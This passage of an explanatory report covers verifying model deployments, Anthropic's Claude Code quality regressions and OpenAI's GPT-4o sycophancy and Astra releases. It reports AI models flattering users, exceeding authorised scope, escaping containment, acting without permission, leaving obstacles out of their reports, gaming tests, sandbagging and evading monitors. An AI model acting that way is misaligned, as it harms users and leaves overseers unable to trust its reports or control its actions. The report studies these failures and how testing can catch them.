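Allowing for rounding made little difference except on CIFAR-10, where Murray's certifier lost more than half of its correct approvals. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, did much worse on CIFAR-10. The share of images it correctly approved fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's comparison allowed for too little rounding error. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each model.

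Murray developed the theory with the help of generative AI and checked it in Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. The Rocq proof covers only one order of addition, and a standard textbook result extends the limit to other orders. The certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

The guarantee also assumes standard rounding and a simple type of network. It doesn't cover fused operations or special hardware routines, so it wouldn't apply to a TensorRT build that uses the default TF32 format. It also becomes useless at low precision, and current language models usually run in 16 bits or fewer. For a sum of 1,000 products, the factor in front of the Σ is about 0.006% in single precision but 63% in 16-bit floating point (float16), and the certifier approved nothing in float16.

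## Releases that ran correctly and still behaved wrongly

A provider could pass every comparison with a reference model and still ship a product that behaves badly. In March and April 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code gave worse answers because the software around the model sent it worse requests. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users because of its training. In both cases, a trusted copy of the model would have given the same kind of answers to the same requests.

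### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code builds each request from a system prompt, the conversation so far and some settings, then sends it to Claude through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in this software. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

| Change | Dates (2026) | Models | What users noticed |
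|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that at medium effort the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a dialog box. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually reversed the change. There was no bug. The tests had correctly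 predicted a small loss of quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

The deletion of Claude's reasoning did involve a bug. Claude normally has access to its earlier reasoning on each new turn, including its reasons for particular edits. The API also caches recent prompts, which makes the next request cheaper, but it drops them after a period of inactivity. To make resuming an old session cheaper, Anthropic intended to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. A message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so Claude could lose its reasoning about the current task. These requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

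Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

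The word limits were meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic used a wider range of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

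A drop of that size is easy to miss, because chance alone can move a benchmark score by a point or two.

Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer were unaffected. Outsiders can't check that against the company's logs, but none of the three causes required a fault in either. If an engineer had replayed Claude Code's requests through a trusted copy of the model, that copy would have received the same medium effort setting and word limits, and the same reasoning would have been missing. Comparing the new settings with the old ones would have revealed the changes to the effort level and the prompt, but Anthropic had made both changes on purpose.

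### What users could measure

Some users found evidence without access to a reference model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although the company's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

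InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the word limits. The user quotes "short and concise", which isn't in the instruction Anthropic described, so both accounts could be true. Other users pointed out that Claude Code delegates some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that only the detailed logs show this. A customer could therefore get answers from a model they didn't expect, even if both models were running correctly.

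### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

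The April 2025 update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. If feedback makes up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody chose that as a goal.

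OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, had generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

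OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI released the update because users responded positively to it in an A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was poor evidence about whether the model had become more flattering, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If people give flattery a thumbs up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and an A/B test that counts the same ratings shows an improvement.

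By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the behavior on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and compared the longer follow-up to a good report on a service outage. Even in the longer post, OpenAI is tentative about the cause and doesn't describe retraining the model without the new feedback signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

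### From intention to product

Developers decide how a model should behave, train it, put it on servers and build a product around it. GPT-4o became sycophantic during the training step, so the fault was in the weights. A hash check would have passed, the activations would have matched those of the trained model, and an exact copy on another company's servers would have been just as sycophantic. The new system prompt reduced the problem, and restoring the earlier weights solved it.

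Claude Code's problems came from the product, not from how the model was trained or served. Only the deletion of reasoning departed from the product's design. The lower effort setting and the word limits worked as designed, but those designs were mistaken.

To find faults like these, a developer needs a written statement of how the product should behave and tests based on that statement. OpenAI had such a statement, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release.

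A simple version of such a test would ask the model 200 factual questions, then ask them again with the user insisting on a wrong answer. Suppose the model gets 180 right the first time and 120 the second. It has given in to the user on about 60 questions, and the tester can tell without a reference model because the correct answers are already known. A tester who only compared two copies of the model would miss this, because both would get 180 right and then 120.

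OpenAI built a test of this type after its models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It checks whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A model with no failures in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3% (with 95% confidence).

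Tests of the model alone wouldn't have found the Claude Code faults, so developers also have to test the whole product. To catch the fault that deleted reasoning, a tester would have needed to leave a session idle for over an hour and then send at least two messages. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning before the first message after the break, so the fault only began with the second.

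Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and gradually release any changes that might reduce intelligence. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

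### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, safety chief Saachi Jain said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done.

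CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain also said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the reports didn't name.

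As with GPT-4o, the fault came from training, so even a perfect deployment would have delivered it to users. This time OpenAI tested for the behaviour it cared about and acted on the results, though the main evidence for this is the company's own description. The decision also came after months of criticism over OpenAI's security incidents, so it doesn't show that the same results would have stopped a release without that criticism.

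Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI released the model despite this finding.

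### What tests of behaviour can miss

A written statement of intended behaviour may be too general to settle a specific question. "Be helpful" doesn't specify how much intelligence Claude Code should give up for a faster answer, and Anthropic and its users disagreed about that even though the tests had measured the trade-off. The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

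A small group of testers can easily miss a rare problem, as happened with Anthropic's spot checks in 2025. But more testers might not have helped with GPT-4o, because the problem was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days of release. The testers who sensed that something was wrong needed either a way to measure it or enough authority to delay the launch without a measurement.

A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The company measures this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of metagaming at 97.6% on a test that tempted models with a forbidden target. Sol's good results on that test may therefore show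 only how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

The post gives metagaming rates for Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three tests, and Astra's was lower on two. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra may recognise tests less often or just mention them less often, and its chain of thought can't show which.

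OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suspects that the newer model sensed it was being tested on biology and held back, consciously or not. One reason for this suspicion is that the model's scores on OpenAI's tests barely changed, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi may be right, but the two sets of tests may also have measured different skills.

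Simulations based on real work instead of invented tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra after release whenever it uses tools. Both methods depend on noticing misbehaviour. Astra could underperform on tests undetected when OpenAI instructed it to, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.
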